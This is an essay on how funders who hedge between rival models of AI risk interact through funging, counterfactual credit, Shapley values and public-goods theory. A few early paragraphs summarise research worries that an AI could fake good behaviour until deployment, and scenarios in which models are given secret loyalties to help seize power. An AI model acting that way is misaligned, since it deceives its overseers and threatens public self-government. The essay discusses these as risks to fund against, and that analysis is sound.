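# Funging and donor coordination when several funders hedge across rival models of AI risk

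## Why a funder would divide its money between rival models of AI risk

Philanthropists who fund work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what the main danger is, and some are unsure. An unsure funder can hedge by dividing its money so that some of it does good whichever account of the danger turns out to be right. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long followed a broad version of this policy, which it calls worldview diversification. Whether a hedge changes anything depends partly on how other funders respond to it.

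A foundation with $100 million for AI safety might have a board that cannot choose between two accounts of the risk. On Model A, the main danger is that misaligned AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend and can no longer correct, so technical alignment research matters most. On Model B, the main danger is that people will use AI that works as intended to cause mass harm or to take and keep power, so governance and security matter most.

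### Model A: losing control

Alignment research, as UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) describes it, studies how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human oversight. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic grants that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he worries about future ones. Overseers can still read what today's systems do, spot the faults and train them away. They will no longer be able to do this once a system does things too complex for them to follow, and a model that behaves well in tests may be doing so only to pass them.

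Hubinger worries most about training AI by reward on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Gathering resources and influence helps an agent succeed at such tasks, and an agent with long-term goals of its own has a reason to fake good behaviour until its developers deploy it. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance that this kind of training would be a catastrophic problem. Nearly two years later it was still the most worrying risk on Hubinger's list, and developers had hardly begun the kind of training that would test it.

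A funder who accepts this pays for research into the inner workings of neural networks, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and ways to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors. The largest such grant so far went to Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders come from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus. Resolution published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* in July 2026; $52 million of the $160 million depends on hiring and computing needs. In their earlier launch announcement, the founders wrote that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by then.

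Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in effect that the field is still working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman. Both camps see the same well-behaved models but disagree about how far that good behaviour will continue as models become more capable. A board with $100 million can't settle that disagreement by reading more papers.

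### Model B: misuse and concentrated power

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes one half of Model B. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that replaces them removes the need for their consent. A leader might order AI systems that are loyal to one person. The head of a company might have a secret loyalty built into one generation of models, which then builds it into the next. Or a handful of people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power through planning, persuasion and hacking.

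The other half is misuse by outsiders. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, covers both in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Barak does not rule out an AI takeover but has come to think it less likely, and expects some warning signs first. Barak is particularly concerned about concentration of power. He expects AI to help defenders of computer networks more than attackers in the long run, but is less sure about biological weapons.

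The resulting grants look quite different from Resolution's. Forethought wants developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and to adopt security that holds even against their own senior executives. It wants governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and to buy military AI from more than one supplier. Barak adds screening of DNA orders and early detection of new viruses. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. Projects of this sort tend to be small. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

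Few people hold either model in its pure form. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar calls the concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, but the organisation still ranks takeover by AI itself first. Barak has doubts about takeover but puts better technical alignment first on the list of things to do, because governments will need trustworthy AI for oversight too. An audit for secret loyalties is useful under both models.

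But the foundation can't fund only the overlap. Barak points out that a remedy for one danger can worsen another, since keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands hinders terrorists but helps would-be autocrats. By the standards of much alignment work, an AI that does exactly what its operator wants is a success, but an operator could use that same AI to carry out a coup. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, mostly assumes that AI systems will obey their operators, though under Model A that obedience is in doubt.

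### Why not back the likelier model?

Suppose the board thinks Model A is 60 per cent likely to be right and its rival 40 per cent, and that success would be worth the same under either model. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the whole $100 million should go to alignment, because each dollar there would have a 60 per cent chance of addressing the real problem, against 40 per cent elsewhere.

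Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, takes this argument seriously in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The debate may be over facts, values or method. Dislike of risk is a poor reason for a charity to hedge between worldviews. Investors spread their money for fear of ruin, Karnofsky observes, but a charity that backs the wrong cause does not go bankrupt. It only fails to do good, and it should accept that risk if the possible gain is large enough.

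A better reason is diminishing returns, which means that the marginal dollar (the next one spent) achieves less than the dollars before it. The first million dollars in a field with little funding pays the best people to do the most obvious work, while the hundredth million pays for projects that every earlier grant passed over. Donors call the amount a project could still use well, before extra money does much less good, its room for more funding. A charity with an excellent record may have almost none, because the record only shows what past donations achieved.

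For causes such as AI risk, Karnofsky guessed that ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. If so, the good done grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the money spent. With the foundation's 60–40 odds and no other funder, the best division is then about $64 million for alignment and $36 million for governance and security, which yields about 36 per cent more expected good than putting everything into alignment. The exact shares matter little, since an even split still yields 35 per cent more than alignment alone.

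The gain from spreading money shrinks as the gap between the models widens. Karnofsky worked an example with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good a bet as each of the others. Equal shares produce 14 units of good, 40 per cent more than the 10 produced by putting everything on the best one. Most of that advantage comes from having nine other places to put the money. With only two models, one five times as good a bet as the other, the best split on the same returns curve is roughly $91 million to $9 million, and it gains just 7 per cent over concentration. Karnofsky limited the argument to worldviews of broadly similar expected value.

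Estimates of that value can also be badly wrong. In a variant of the example, one of the ten worldviews turns out to be worth 1,000 units and another worth nothing, but the funder can't tell in advance which ones. Spreading the money then does almost five times as well as concentrating it, because a funder who backs all ten worldviews is sure to back the most valuable one. This variant seems closer to the situation in AI, where a funder who leans 60–40 toward one worldview is guessing about systems nobody has built.

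The steepness of the curve is also a guess, and the point where it flattens changes over time. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year would cover the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk. Ten years later Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one organisation. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that programme reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and names staff time as the main limit on its own grantmaking. Resolution's founders also mention a shortage of experienced researchers. For Model B, Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled concentration of power, and Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists information security and policy work in neglected countries among the areas where funders see few promising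 applications. A new foundation with $50 million for each model would probably run short of people before worthwhile tasks.

### Fair bargains and open options

Karnofsky gave another argument for dividing money, which applies to worldviews that differ in their values and so have no common measure of good. If people with different values bargained behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knew who would end up rich, they might well agree that whoever got far more than the rest would put some money into each person's most important cause, up to the point of strongly diminishing returns. The rich person would give up about half of the good, by their own values, that concentrating the money would have done, and the others would gain far more than that. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to share the winnings.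 Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money.

This bargain fits a disagreement between people who value animals and people who do not better than it fits one between Models A and B. Someone who fears a rogue AI and someone who fears a coup mostly want the same future, one that people in general still govern, but they disagree about what threatens it, and one of them may be mistaken. Diminishing returns are therefore a stronger reason than the bargain to divide money between these two models.

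Option value, the worth of being able to change course later, applies better here. A funder that works in several causes has staff who know each of them and grantees who can grow, so it can shift quickly if its best guess changes. The foundation could see evidence for either model. An AI system caught pursuing a hidden long-term goal would strengthen the case for Model A, and a government that tried to replace its officials with loyal machines would strengthen the case for Model B. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money alone would not produce a quick response. Coefficient Giving now gives that as a reason to fund them before the need peaks.

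Karnofsky thought this made sense only for relatively large funders. He excluded individuals giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, and anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. A donor giving $100,000 barely runs into diminishing returns. The last dollar does about as much good as the first, so all the money should go wherever the first dollar should. The foundation with $100 million is a borderline case, because over five years it would spend $20 million a year, at the low end of the range Karnofsky had in mind for a single cause.

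### The practice now

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, keeps the earlier conclusion but reorders the reasons. The first reason is now that some moral outlooks share no common scale, a claim Coefficient Giving admits is controversial. Diminishing returns and the ability to adapt follow, and the veil of ignorance argument no longer appears. Smaller donors and those with firmer convictions may still do well to focus on one area. Coefficient Giving divides its money among four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals.

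Models A and B both fall within global catastrophic risk, so the policy as written does not require a split between them. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams do something similar within that category, hedging over when transformative AI might arrive.

The foundation could hedge internally by dividing its budget into buckets, an idea Open Philanthropy set out in 2018. It would reserve each bucket for one worldview and spend it by that worldview's standards, as if the money belonged to a different person. The foundation might give $50 million to an alignment bucket and another $50 million to one for governance and security. The people running the buckets could trade, with one group agreeing to give up money if the danger it focuses on turns out smaller than expected. Open Philanthropy called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled", though useful as a starting point, and wanted the shares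 to reflect how plausible each worldview is and how good its opportunities are.

### Other people's money

Each of these reasons depends on what other funders do. Besides Coefficient Giving, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Astralis Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences, among others. Returns diminish as their combined spending grows. If other funders have already paid for the best alignment projects, the foundation's first dollar for alignment brings a much lower return, and the $64 million to $36 million division no longer holds.

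Other funders' giving also changes what counts as a fair bargain between worldviews. Open Philanthropy noted in 2018 that if 99 per cent of the world's philanthropy followed one of two equally appealing worldviews, a funder would have an argument for favouring the neglected one. A foundation also gains less option value from supporting a governance field if another funder already sustains it and keeps it ready to grow. Karnofsky's line between large and small donors moves too, because a sum that transforms an empty field makes little difference in a crowded one.

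These funders also support some of the same grantees. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of one research group. If the foundation added $10 million for alignment work there, any of the three could give less in response, which donors call funging, and spend the difference on governance.

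## Funging and the counterfactual effect of a grant

Funging occurs when one funder gives less to a project because another has given to it. If FAR.AI's other supporters responded to the foundation's $10 million grant by cutting their own grants by $7 million, FAR.AI would gain only $3 million, and the other supporters would have $7 million to spend elsewhere. The funging rate, f, is the share of the grant that other funders offset, which is 0.7 in this example.

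"Funging" comes from "fungibility", the quality that makes one dollar as good as any other. Much of the thinking about it comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has advised Good Ventures and many smaller donors. In 2014 GiveWell still wrote about donors "canceling out" one another. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) defines funging as spending that crowds out money that would otherwise have come from other sources, and the glossary to a GiveWell podcast recorded in April 2026 gives the same meaning.

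The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This difference includes how other funders respond to the grant, so a donor who ignores funging counts only part of the effect.

### What a displaced dollar is worth

A gift that displaces other money leaves the project with a little more and leaves some other funder free to pay for the next thing on its list. The value of a dollar given to project X is therefore

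(1 − f) × V(X) + f × V(Y)

where V(X) is the good that a dollar does at X and V(Y) is the good it does wherever the displaced funder sends it.

GiveWell makes this kind of calculation for the charities it recommends. *The fungibility question* (GiveWell, 2024) uses the example of a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimated a 20 per cent chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65 per cent chance in Togo, that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme if GiveWell did not. It guessed that money displaced from the larger funder, the Global Fund, would do about 14 per cent as much good elsewhere. On those figures, a dollar counts as 83 cents in Sokoto and 44 cents in Togo. GiveWell rated the programme at around 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. Without the discount, these ratings would be roughly 36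 and 25.

A rate reached this way is an average, since in any one case the other funder either provides the money or does not. When a reader asked where the 20 and 65 per cent came from, a GiveWell staff member replied that such estimates are "necessarily subjective guesses", though GiveWell has sometimes checked later whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere.

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to an alignment group and f is 0.7. The group gains $300,000, and other funders have $700,000 to redirect. The value of the gift therefore depends partly on where that $700,000 goes.

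| Where the freed $700,000 goes | Value of each freed dollar to the donor | Worth of the $1 million gift |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good work | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Work half as good | 0.5 | $650,000 |
| Work that does as much harm as the group does good | −1 | −$400,000 |

If the money that another funder frees up goes to equally good work, the donor has no reason to mind funging, even though the alignment group gained less than a third of what the donor sent. Hoffman argues in *GiveWell*, part of a case study of the evaluator, that when one donor fills a gap and another with similar priorities then spends the money elsewhere, the result may differ little from what would have happened if they had swapped places.

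But even donors who agree completely can overestimate the value of a gift. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, puts a recent GiveWell grant for mosquito nets at about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark, and GiveWell's marginal grants at about 6 times. A donor who pays for nets that GiveWell would have bought anyway has in effect paid for a marginal grant, and should value the gift at about 6 times the benchmark. Giving to the marginal grant directly would have done no more good.

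The harmful case is plausible in AI safety. A donor who fears autocrats might give to an alignment group, and the displaced funder, more afraid of terrorists, might spend the freed money on a campaign to keep the most capable models in very few hands. If f is the funging rate, the gift does net harm when each freed dollar does more than (1 − f) ÷ f dollars' worth of damage. That threshold is about $0.43 when f is 0.7 and $2.33 when f is 0.3.

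Most disagreement over Models A and B is milder than that. Someone who thinks Model A is 60 per cent likely, and who ignores diminishing returns, values a governance dollar at two-thirds of an alignment dollar. If the freed money goes to governance, this donor's $1 million is still worth about $767,000. Funging hurts donors with firmer convictions far more. For someone who is 95 per cent sure of Model A, the same gift is worth about $337,000.

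The effect of a grant also depends on which funder it displaces. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, Abraham Rowe points out that persuading a funder to move $1 million from work that does 95 units of good per dollar to work that does 105 gains as much as moving it from useless work to work that does 10. The loss from displacing a funder likewise depends on what that funder does with the freed money. Little is lost if a careful funder has plenty of other good options, but the full value of the displaced money is lost if the funder's next idea is worthless.

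### Effects that resemble funging

A grantee can offset an earmarked gift even if no other funder changes its grants. If a donor earmarks $1 million for a group's research into the inner workings of neural networks, the group can shift $1 million of its unrestricted money from that research to its policy team. The group has $1 million more overall, so f is zero, but the research has gained nothing. The donor can guard against this in the grant agreement, for example by requiring total spending on the research to rise, but the agreement does not bind other funders.

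Crowding in, which GiveWell calls leverage, is the reverse of funging, and the formula represents it with a negative f. GiveWell illustrates the difference with a wedding registry. Once a great-aunt has bought the toaster, nobody else needs to, but if guests have bought six of the twelve place settings, a late guest may decide to complete the set. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of a charity whose $1 million for mosquito nets draws in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as valuable. Here f is −0.4, and the charity's $1 million is worth as much as $1.2 million spent on nets.

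GiveWell has changed how it counts government money that a charity's spending draws in. In its example, a charity buys $5,000 of pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government could have saved 250 by spending its share elsewhere. GiveWell's 2011 method divided the whole $10,000 by 1,000 lives, which gives $10 a life. Since late 2017, GiveWell has counted only the charity's own $5,000 and credited the charity with 750 lives, at about $6.67 each. The newer method matches the formula but requires more guesswork about what governments would have done.

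A project can also run out of good uses for money. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI safety funder ARM Fund, mentions a researcher who does good work with $100,000 but might not use more as productively. That lowers V(X), whatever other donors do. The two effects often occur together, because funders tend to leave a project as its good uses for money run out. In 2014 GiveWell accepted donors cancelling one another out for this reason, but it wanted to avoid some donors aiming at an exact total and withdrawing a dollar for every dollar that someone else adds.

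Lewars, who runs a fund and an advisory business for large donors, doubts that "full" means much, since almost any project could absorb more money. He prefers to consider how cost-effective the next project would be. The nets grant funds that country's campaigns down to about 16 times the benchmark, and the next project might come in at 12 times, still twice the level at which GiveWell stops funding. A related dispute followed Coefficient Giving's announcement in July 2026 that it would give $1 billion that year to GiveWell's recommendations. In the comments on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, one reader thought that the sum covered most or all of GiveWell's grants for the year, freeing other donors to give elsewhere. Another objected that GiveWell might grant more if it received more. A further gift may add its full amount to that year's grants if GiveWell can increase their total, but it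 adds nothing if GiveWell can't.

### Money that a large funder spends later

A displaced funder may not spend the freed money at once. Carl Shulman (2013), in *How to think about displacing Good Ventures in funding GiveWell Labs?*, discussed GiveWell's own budget, which projected about $1.2 million of expenses and $850,000 of revenue. Good Ventures could easily have covered the difference. If it would have done so, a small donor's gift to GiveWell would leave the research unchanged and add to Good Ventures' reserves.

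Shulman compared this with putting the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds a donor's charitable money until the donor picks a recipient. Good Ventures might invest the money more cheaply and choose recipients just as well. But a donor with a separate account can still disagree with Good Ventures later, which has some value if the donor expects their views to diverge. Ben Kuhn pointed out in the comments that GiveWell had committed itself to finding outside donors, so a gift might mostly save its founders' fundraising time.

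Reserves are worth something only if the funder spends them in time. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* (Tristan Cook, 2023) models the case in which advanced AI arrives before the funder has spent them. In the model, a small donor can give to A, which does a units of good per dollar, or to B, which does b, a smaller number. A large funder will cover everything A needs this year, so a dollar given to A leaves the large funder with one more dollar, a funging rate of 1. The large funder pays only for work as good as A, and each year it spends a constant share, r, of its starting capital.

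Cook assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, arrives after t years and that money has no charitable use afterwards. By then the large funder has spent a share rt of its capital, or all of it if rt has reached 1. The small donor's dollar to A has therefore done a × min(rt, 1) units of good, where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. B is better if b is larger than that. If the funder spends 5 per cent a year and AGI comes in ten years, half the dollar never gets used, so B is better if it is more than half as good as A.

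Nobody knows r or t, so Cook used a range of values for each. For r he used a guess at Open Philanthropy's spending on global health, and for t he used forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2039. With these inputs, a gift to one of GiveWell's top charities was worth 55 per cent of its face value. With a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 instead, it was worth about 35 per cent.

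A reader objected that the world might change slowly after AGI, leaving time to give. Cook replied by adding a term, (1 − min(rt, 1)) × p × c, where p is the chance of such a slow transition and c is how good giving opportunities would be during it, relative to A. The term raised the result by around 5 percentage points. He thought the effect was real but probably smaller than the model suggested. He also granted that the model holds the funder's spending plan fixed, whereas a funder might spend faster if the transition were slow. The model leaves out changes of pace such as Coefficient Giving's increase for 2026, from an earlier commitment of $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving describes this as a one-off surge, so it is weak evidence about r in later years.

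The deadline is stricter for AI safety than for mosquito nets, because research on how to control a system is of little use once that system has escaped control or turned out to be safe. Suppose the donor's $1 million to the alignment group frees $700,000 for equally good work, but half of that $700,000 is still unspent when dangerous systems arrive. The gift is then worth $650,000, the same as if the whole $700,000 had been spent promptly on work half as good.

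A donor can avoid much of this funging by supporting projects that large funders will not. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, predicts that a large influx of philanthropic money will reach AI safety slowly and unevenly. It recommends that individuals give before it arrives, especially to neglected projects that the biggest funders are unlikely to seed. A gift to such a project displaces little other money because few other donors would have funded it.

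### What grantmakers mean by "counterfactual"

When grantmakers ask an applicant about the counterfactual, they usually want to know whether the project would get the money anyway. EA Funds used to ask this in a section of its application form called "Alternatives to funding", according to *EA Funds*, a page in the grants directory Grantable that covers the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds has since closed that fund and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* advises applicants to tell each funder about every other application. It mentions a case where Open Philanthropy and EA Funds' infrastructure fund both approved a grantee and then settled who would pay what.

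Sometimes a grant pays for work that no other funder would support. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million for a net campaign in one province of the Democratic Republic of Congo, partly because it believed no one else would fill the gap. More often, some of the work would have happened without the grant. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026) estimates that the grant will lead to the distribution of about 92 million nets, of which 46 million would not otherwise reach anyone. Without the grant, some provinces would have had a smaller campaign or received nets more slowly.

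On the GiveWell podcast, researchers said their funding for nets might affect either whether a campaign happens at all or how soon the next one comes. A late campaign can be almost as bad as none if the old nets wore out long before it. The same problem arises when an alignment grant brings a project forward by a year, and a yes-or-no question on a form won't capture this effect on timing.

Applicants have the awkward task of showing that well-informed funders like their project but will not pay for all of it. In its appeal for donations, Forethought addressed why other funders hadn't covered its needs. It said that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving had evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors.

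A grantmaker has some reason to be suspicious of a project nobody else wants to fund. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* describes this as a form of the winner's curse, in which whoever values a thing most tends to have overvalued it. If others could have funded a project, a grantmaker's money makes a difference only when they all declined, and their refusals are evidence against it. So a low funging rate often comes with a lower V(X). The inference is weaker when the other funders never considered the project, or rejected it because they hold a different model of AI risk.

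Grantmakers also use the word "counterfactual" to claim credit. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) praises organisations such as Coefficient Giving for "counterfactually seeding" effective groups and careers, meaning they would not have started otherwise. Several funders can truthfully make that claim about the same group.

### Credit when every funder was necessary

Suppose a laboratory needs $30 million to open, and three funders each give $10 million. If any one of them withdrew, the laboratory would not open, so the counterfactual effect of each grant is the whole laboratory. If each funder claims that effect in its annual report, adding up the claims counts the same laboratory three times.

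This double counting can lead to worse choices. In an example that Sempere discusses, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If each expects the other to back the joint project, each compares 15 with 10 and backs it too. They do 15 units of good in total, when the two separate projects would have done 20.

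Funging produces the opposite error, in which the funders' counterfactual effects add up to less than the total good done. In another of Sempere's cases, a charity spends $1 million on nets. Otherwise DFID, then Britain's aid department, would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it now spends that money on something half as valuable. The total good done is worth $1.25 million. The charity's counterfactual effect is $750,000 and DFID's is $250,000, which leaves $250,000 credited to neither. At the extreme, if two funders would each have paid for the same project alone, both have a counterfactual effect of zero on it.

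Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of arrival. The charity adds $1 million if it comes first and $750,000 if it comes second, so it gets $875,000. The department adds $500,000 if it comes first and $250,000 if it comes second, so it gets $375,000. The shares always sum to the total, and no funder gains credit by waiting for the others to go first.

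Shapley values are a sensible way to divide credit but a risky way to choose grants. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can do 15 units of good by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere. Her Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5, so choosing by Shapley value would lead her to the worse option. A proper calculation would arguably treat Bob's payment as fixed, but then it reduces to the ordinary counterfactual. Sempere's worry about Alice and Bob has more force when funders watch one another and decide afresh every year, because their choices are not yet fixed. The formula with f is a better guide to where the next dollar should go, provided f reflects how the other funders will respond.

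Shapley shares also depend on how one counts the participants. Sempere imagines an organisation that spends $100,000 on reminders and so raises vaccination in an Indian state of 10 million people from 30 to 35 per cent. If the government counts as one participant, the organisation gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the organisation's credit falls to about 45,000, though the number of vaccinations is the same. A foundation could likewise shift the credit for a jointly funded project by listing its alignment and governance buckets as two funders, even if its grants stayed the same.

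## When other funders' moves cancel a hedge

Economists have studied a close relative of funging, the private provision of public goods, since at least the 1970s. A public good, such as a lighthouse or research that makes AI safer, benefits everyone no matter who paid for it. The best-known result is that moving money from one contributor to another can leave total contributions unchanged. Similarly, when a funder moves money from alignment to governance, other funders' moves can leave the total for each unchanged.

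### The neutrality theorem

Suppose Anna gives $300 a year to a village library and Ben gives $500. A new tax then transfers $100 from Ben to Anna. If Anna now gives $400 and Ben gives $400, the library still has $800 and each of them has as much left to spend as before. Both were content with that outcome before the tax, so neither has a reason to change it now.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that this holds for any number of givers, however much their tastes differ. Economists had assumed the opposite, because some people give away more of an extra dollar than others do. The proof is short. Let giver i have income yᵢ and give gᵢ, and let G be the sum of all gifts. Each giver stops when the last dollar is worth as much kept as given. How much the giver then keeps depends only on the size of G, so we can write it as kᵢ(G).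 Each giver's budget is

yᵢ = kᵢ(G) + gᵢ

and adding up all the budgets gives

Y = Σkᵢ(G) + G

where Y is the givers' combined income. The individual incomes have dropped out, so G depends on Y and not on who holds it.

The theorem holds only if everyone who gains or loses income already gives, and nobody loses more than they give. Ben can cut his gift to zero, but he can't take money out of the library. If the tax took $600 from him, he would have to spend less on himself, and the library's total would change. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that a large enough redistribution changes who contributes, and with it the total. Economists say that a giver who has stopped giving is at a corner.

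Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, describe the theorem in a way that suits foundations. As long as the same people keep giving, and a dollar buys each of them the same amount of the public good, the group behaves like a single giver with a combined budget. The theorem also implies a result that surprised economists at the time, as Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) recall in *Guest editor's introduction*. If a government taxes the givers and spends the proceeds on the good they already support, they cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Public Goods*, a lone giver who bears the whole cost of the government's contribution offsets all of it, but usually offsets only part if an outsider pays, which adds new money instead of moving the giver's own.

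### Several public goods at once

A hedge involves at least two public goods, and Warr warned that his proof does not extend directly to that case. With several goods, adding up the budgets removes more unknowns than equations, so the system no longer determines the answer. The following year Kemp argued that neutrality still holds if every giver supports every good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian doubted that givers would behave that way. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) explains that they mostly don't, because with two or more public goods some givers will certainly give nothing to at least one of them, unless their preferences happen to line up. With a single good, this is possible but not certain.

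Their main example has two givers and two goods, X and Y. The first giver wants X to receive twice as much as Y, and the second wants the reverse. Both also want money for themselves. Together they have $9 million. When the first giver holds between $1 million and $3 million of it, X gets $2 million and Y gets $4 million regardless of the exact split, because the second giver supports both goods and offsets any change in the first giver's contributions. When the first giver holds between $3 million and $6 million, each giver supports only the good they prefer, and any transfer of income between them changes the totals. When the first giver holds between $6 million and $8 million, the totals are constant again, at the first giver's preferred ratio, with $4 million for X and $2 million for Y.

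Neutrality in this example needs only one good that both givers support. In larger groups, it can hold through a chain of funders in which each shares a good with the next. Suppose one funder gives only to alignment, another only to governance, and a third to both. If $10 million of income moves from the first funder to the second, the third can put $10 million more into alignment and $10 million less into governance, and the totals stay the same. An earlier theorem of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian had required the combined wealth of funders who support the same set of goods to stay the same, but Cornes and Itaya showed that an unbroken chain is enough.

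### A model with two fields

A simple model shows what this means for the foundation with $100 million, here called H. A second funder, R, also supports AI safety. Each has a credence p, meaning the probability it gives to Model A. The money from all funders that goes to alignment is A, and the money that goes to governance and security is B. These are the field totals. Each funder wants to make

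p·ln(A) + (1 − p)·ln(B)

as large as possible, where ln is the natural logarithm. With logarithms, every doubling of a field does the same amount of good, whether it takes the field from $10 million to $20 million or from $100 million to $200 million.

One more dollar for alignment is worth p/A, and one more for governance is worth (1 − p)/B. A funder is satisfied when these are equal, which happens when A is exactly the share p of all the money. A funder with p = 0.6 therefore wants 60 per cent of everybody's money in alignment, not just 60 per cent of its own. (Karnofsky's returns curve gave 64 per cent for the same odds, because returns fall off a little more slowly on it.)

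So each funder multiplies p by the total of all budgets, subtracts what others already give to alignment, and gives alignment the difference, or as close to it as its budget allows. It gives the rest of its budget to governance. Below, 60/40 means $60 million for alignment and $40 million for governance.

### A like-minded funder undoes the hedge

Suppose R has $50 million and both funders start with p = 0.6. H gives 60/40, R gives 30/20, and the field totals are 90/60, as both want. Then H's board reads worrying papers about coups, lowers its p to 0.5, and splits its budget evenly.

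| H gives | R responds with | Field totals |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 30/20 | 90/60 |
| 50/50 | 40/10 | 90/60 |
| 40/60 | 50/0 | 90/60 |
| 25/75 | 50/0 | 75/75 |

R still wants a 90/60 split, so it moves $10 million the other way. The funging rate on the money H moved is 1. H's annual report shows a balanced portfolio, but the split across the field is the same as before the board changed its mind.

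R can keep doing this only while it has governance grants left to cut. It began with $20 million of them, so it can cancel a shift by H of up to $20 million. Beyond that, each dollar H moves changes the totals by a dollar. If H gives 25/75, R would like to give $65 million to alignment but has only $50 million. The totals become 75/75, which is what H now wants.

H does not need to work this out in advance. Suppose it gives 50/50 and R responds with 40/10. H then adjusts to the new totals by giving 35/65. R responds with 50/0, and H moves to 25/75, after which neither wants to change. H's hedge failed at first because H split only its own budget evenly, while R was adjusting its grants to change the split of the field's total funding.

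Before H changed its mind, the two funders' agreement about p fixed the total for each field but not how much each funder should give. H at 60/40 with R at 30/20 gives totals of 90/60, and so does H at 90/10 with R at 0/50. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, make the same point about the general theory, in which a range of individual contributions to several public goods can produce the same totals. Cornes and Itaya call this a coordination problem. Two funders who agree completely could both drop the same field because each expected the other to cover it.

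### A convinced funder pays for someone else's hedge

Now let H have p = 0.6 again, and let R, still with $50 million, be 90 per cent sure of Model A. Of the combined $150 million, R wants $135 million in alignment and H wants $90 million. R gives all $50 million to alignment, and H gives $40 million to alignment and $60 million to the other area. The totals are $90 million and $60 million, the same as if R had agreed with H.

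Without R, H would have given $60 million to alignment and $40 million to governance. R's $50 million, all of it for alignment, therefore raised total alignment funding by $30 million and governance funding by $20 million. R's strong view about AI risk had no effect on the overall split. If R had given everything to governance instead, H would have given $90 million to alignment and $10 million to governance, and the totals would have been the same.

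If R then finds another $10 million for alignment, the combined budget rises to $160 million and H wants 60 per cent of it, or $96 million, in alignment. H changes its own split to $36 million for alignment and $64 million for governance. Alignment gains $6 million in total and governance gains $4 million, so the funging rate is 0.4. This is lower than when H moved money it already had, because the new $10 million enlarges the combined budget and H wants both fields to get part of the increase. For new money to alignment, f is 1 − p, where p is the adjusting funder's.

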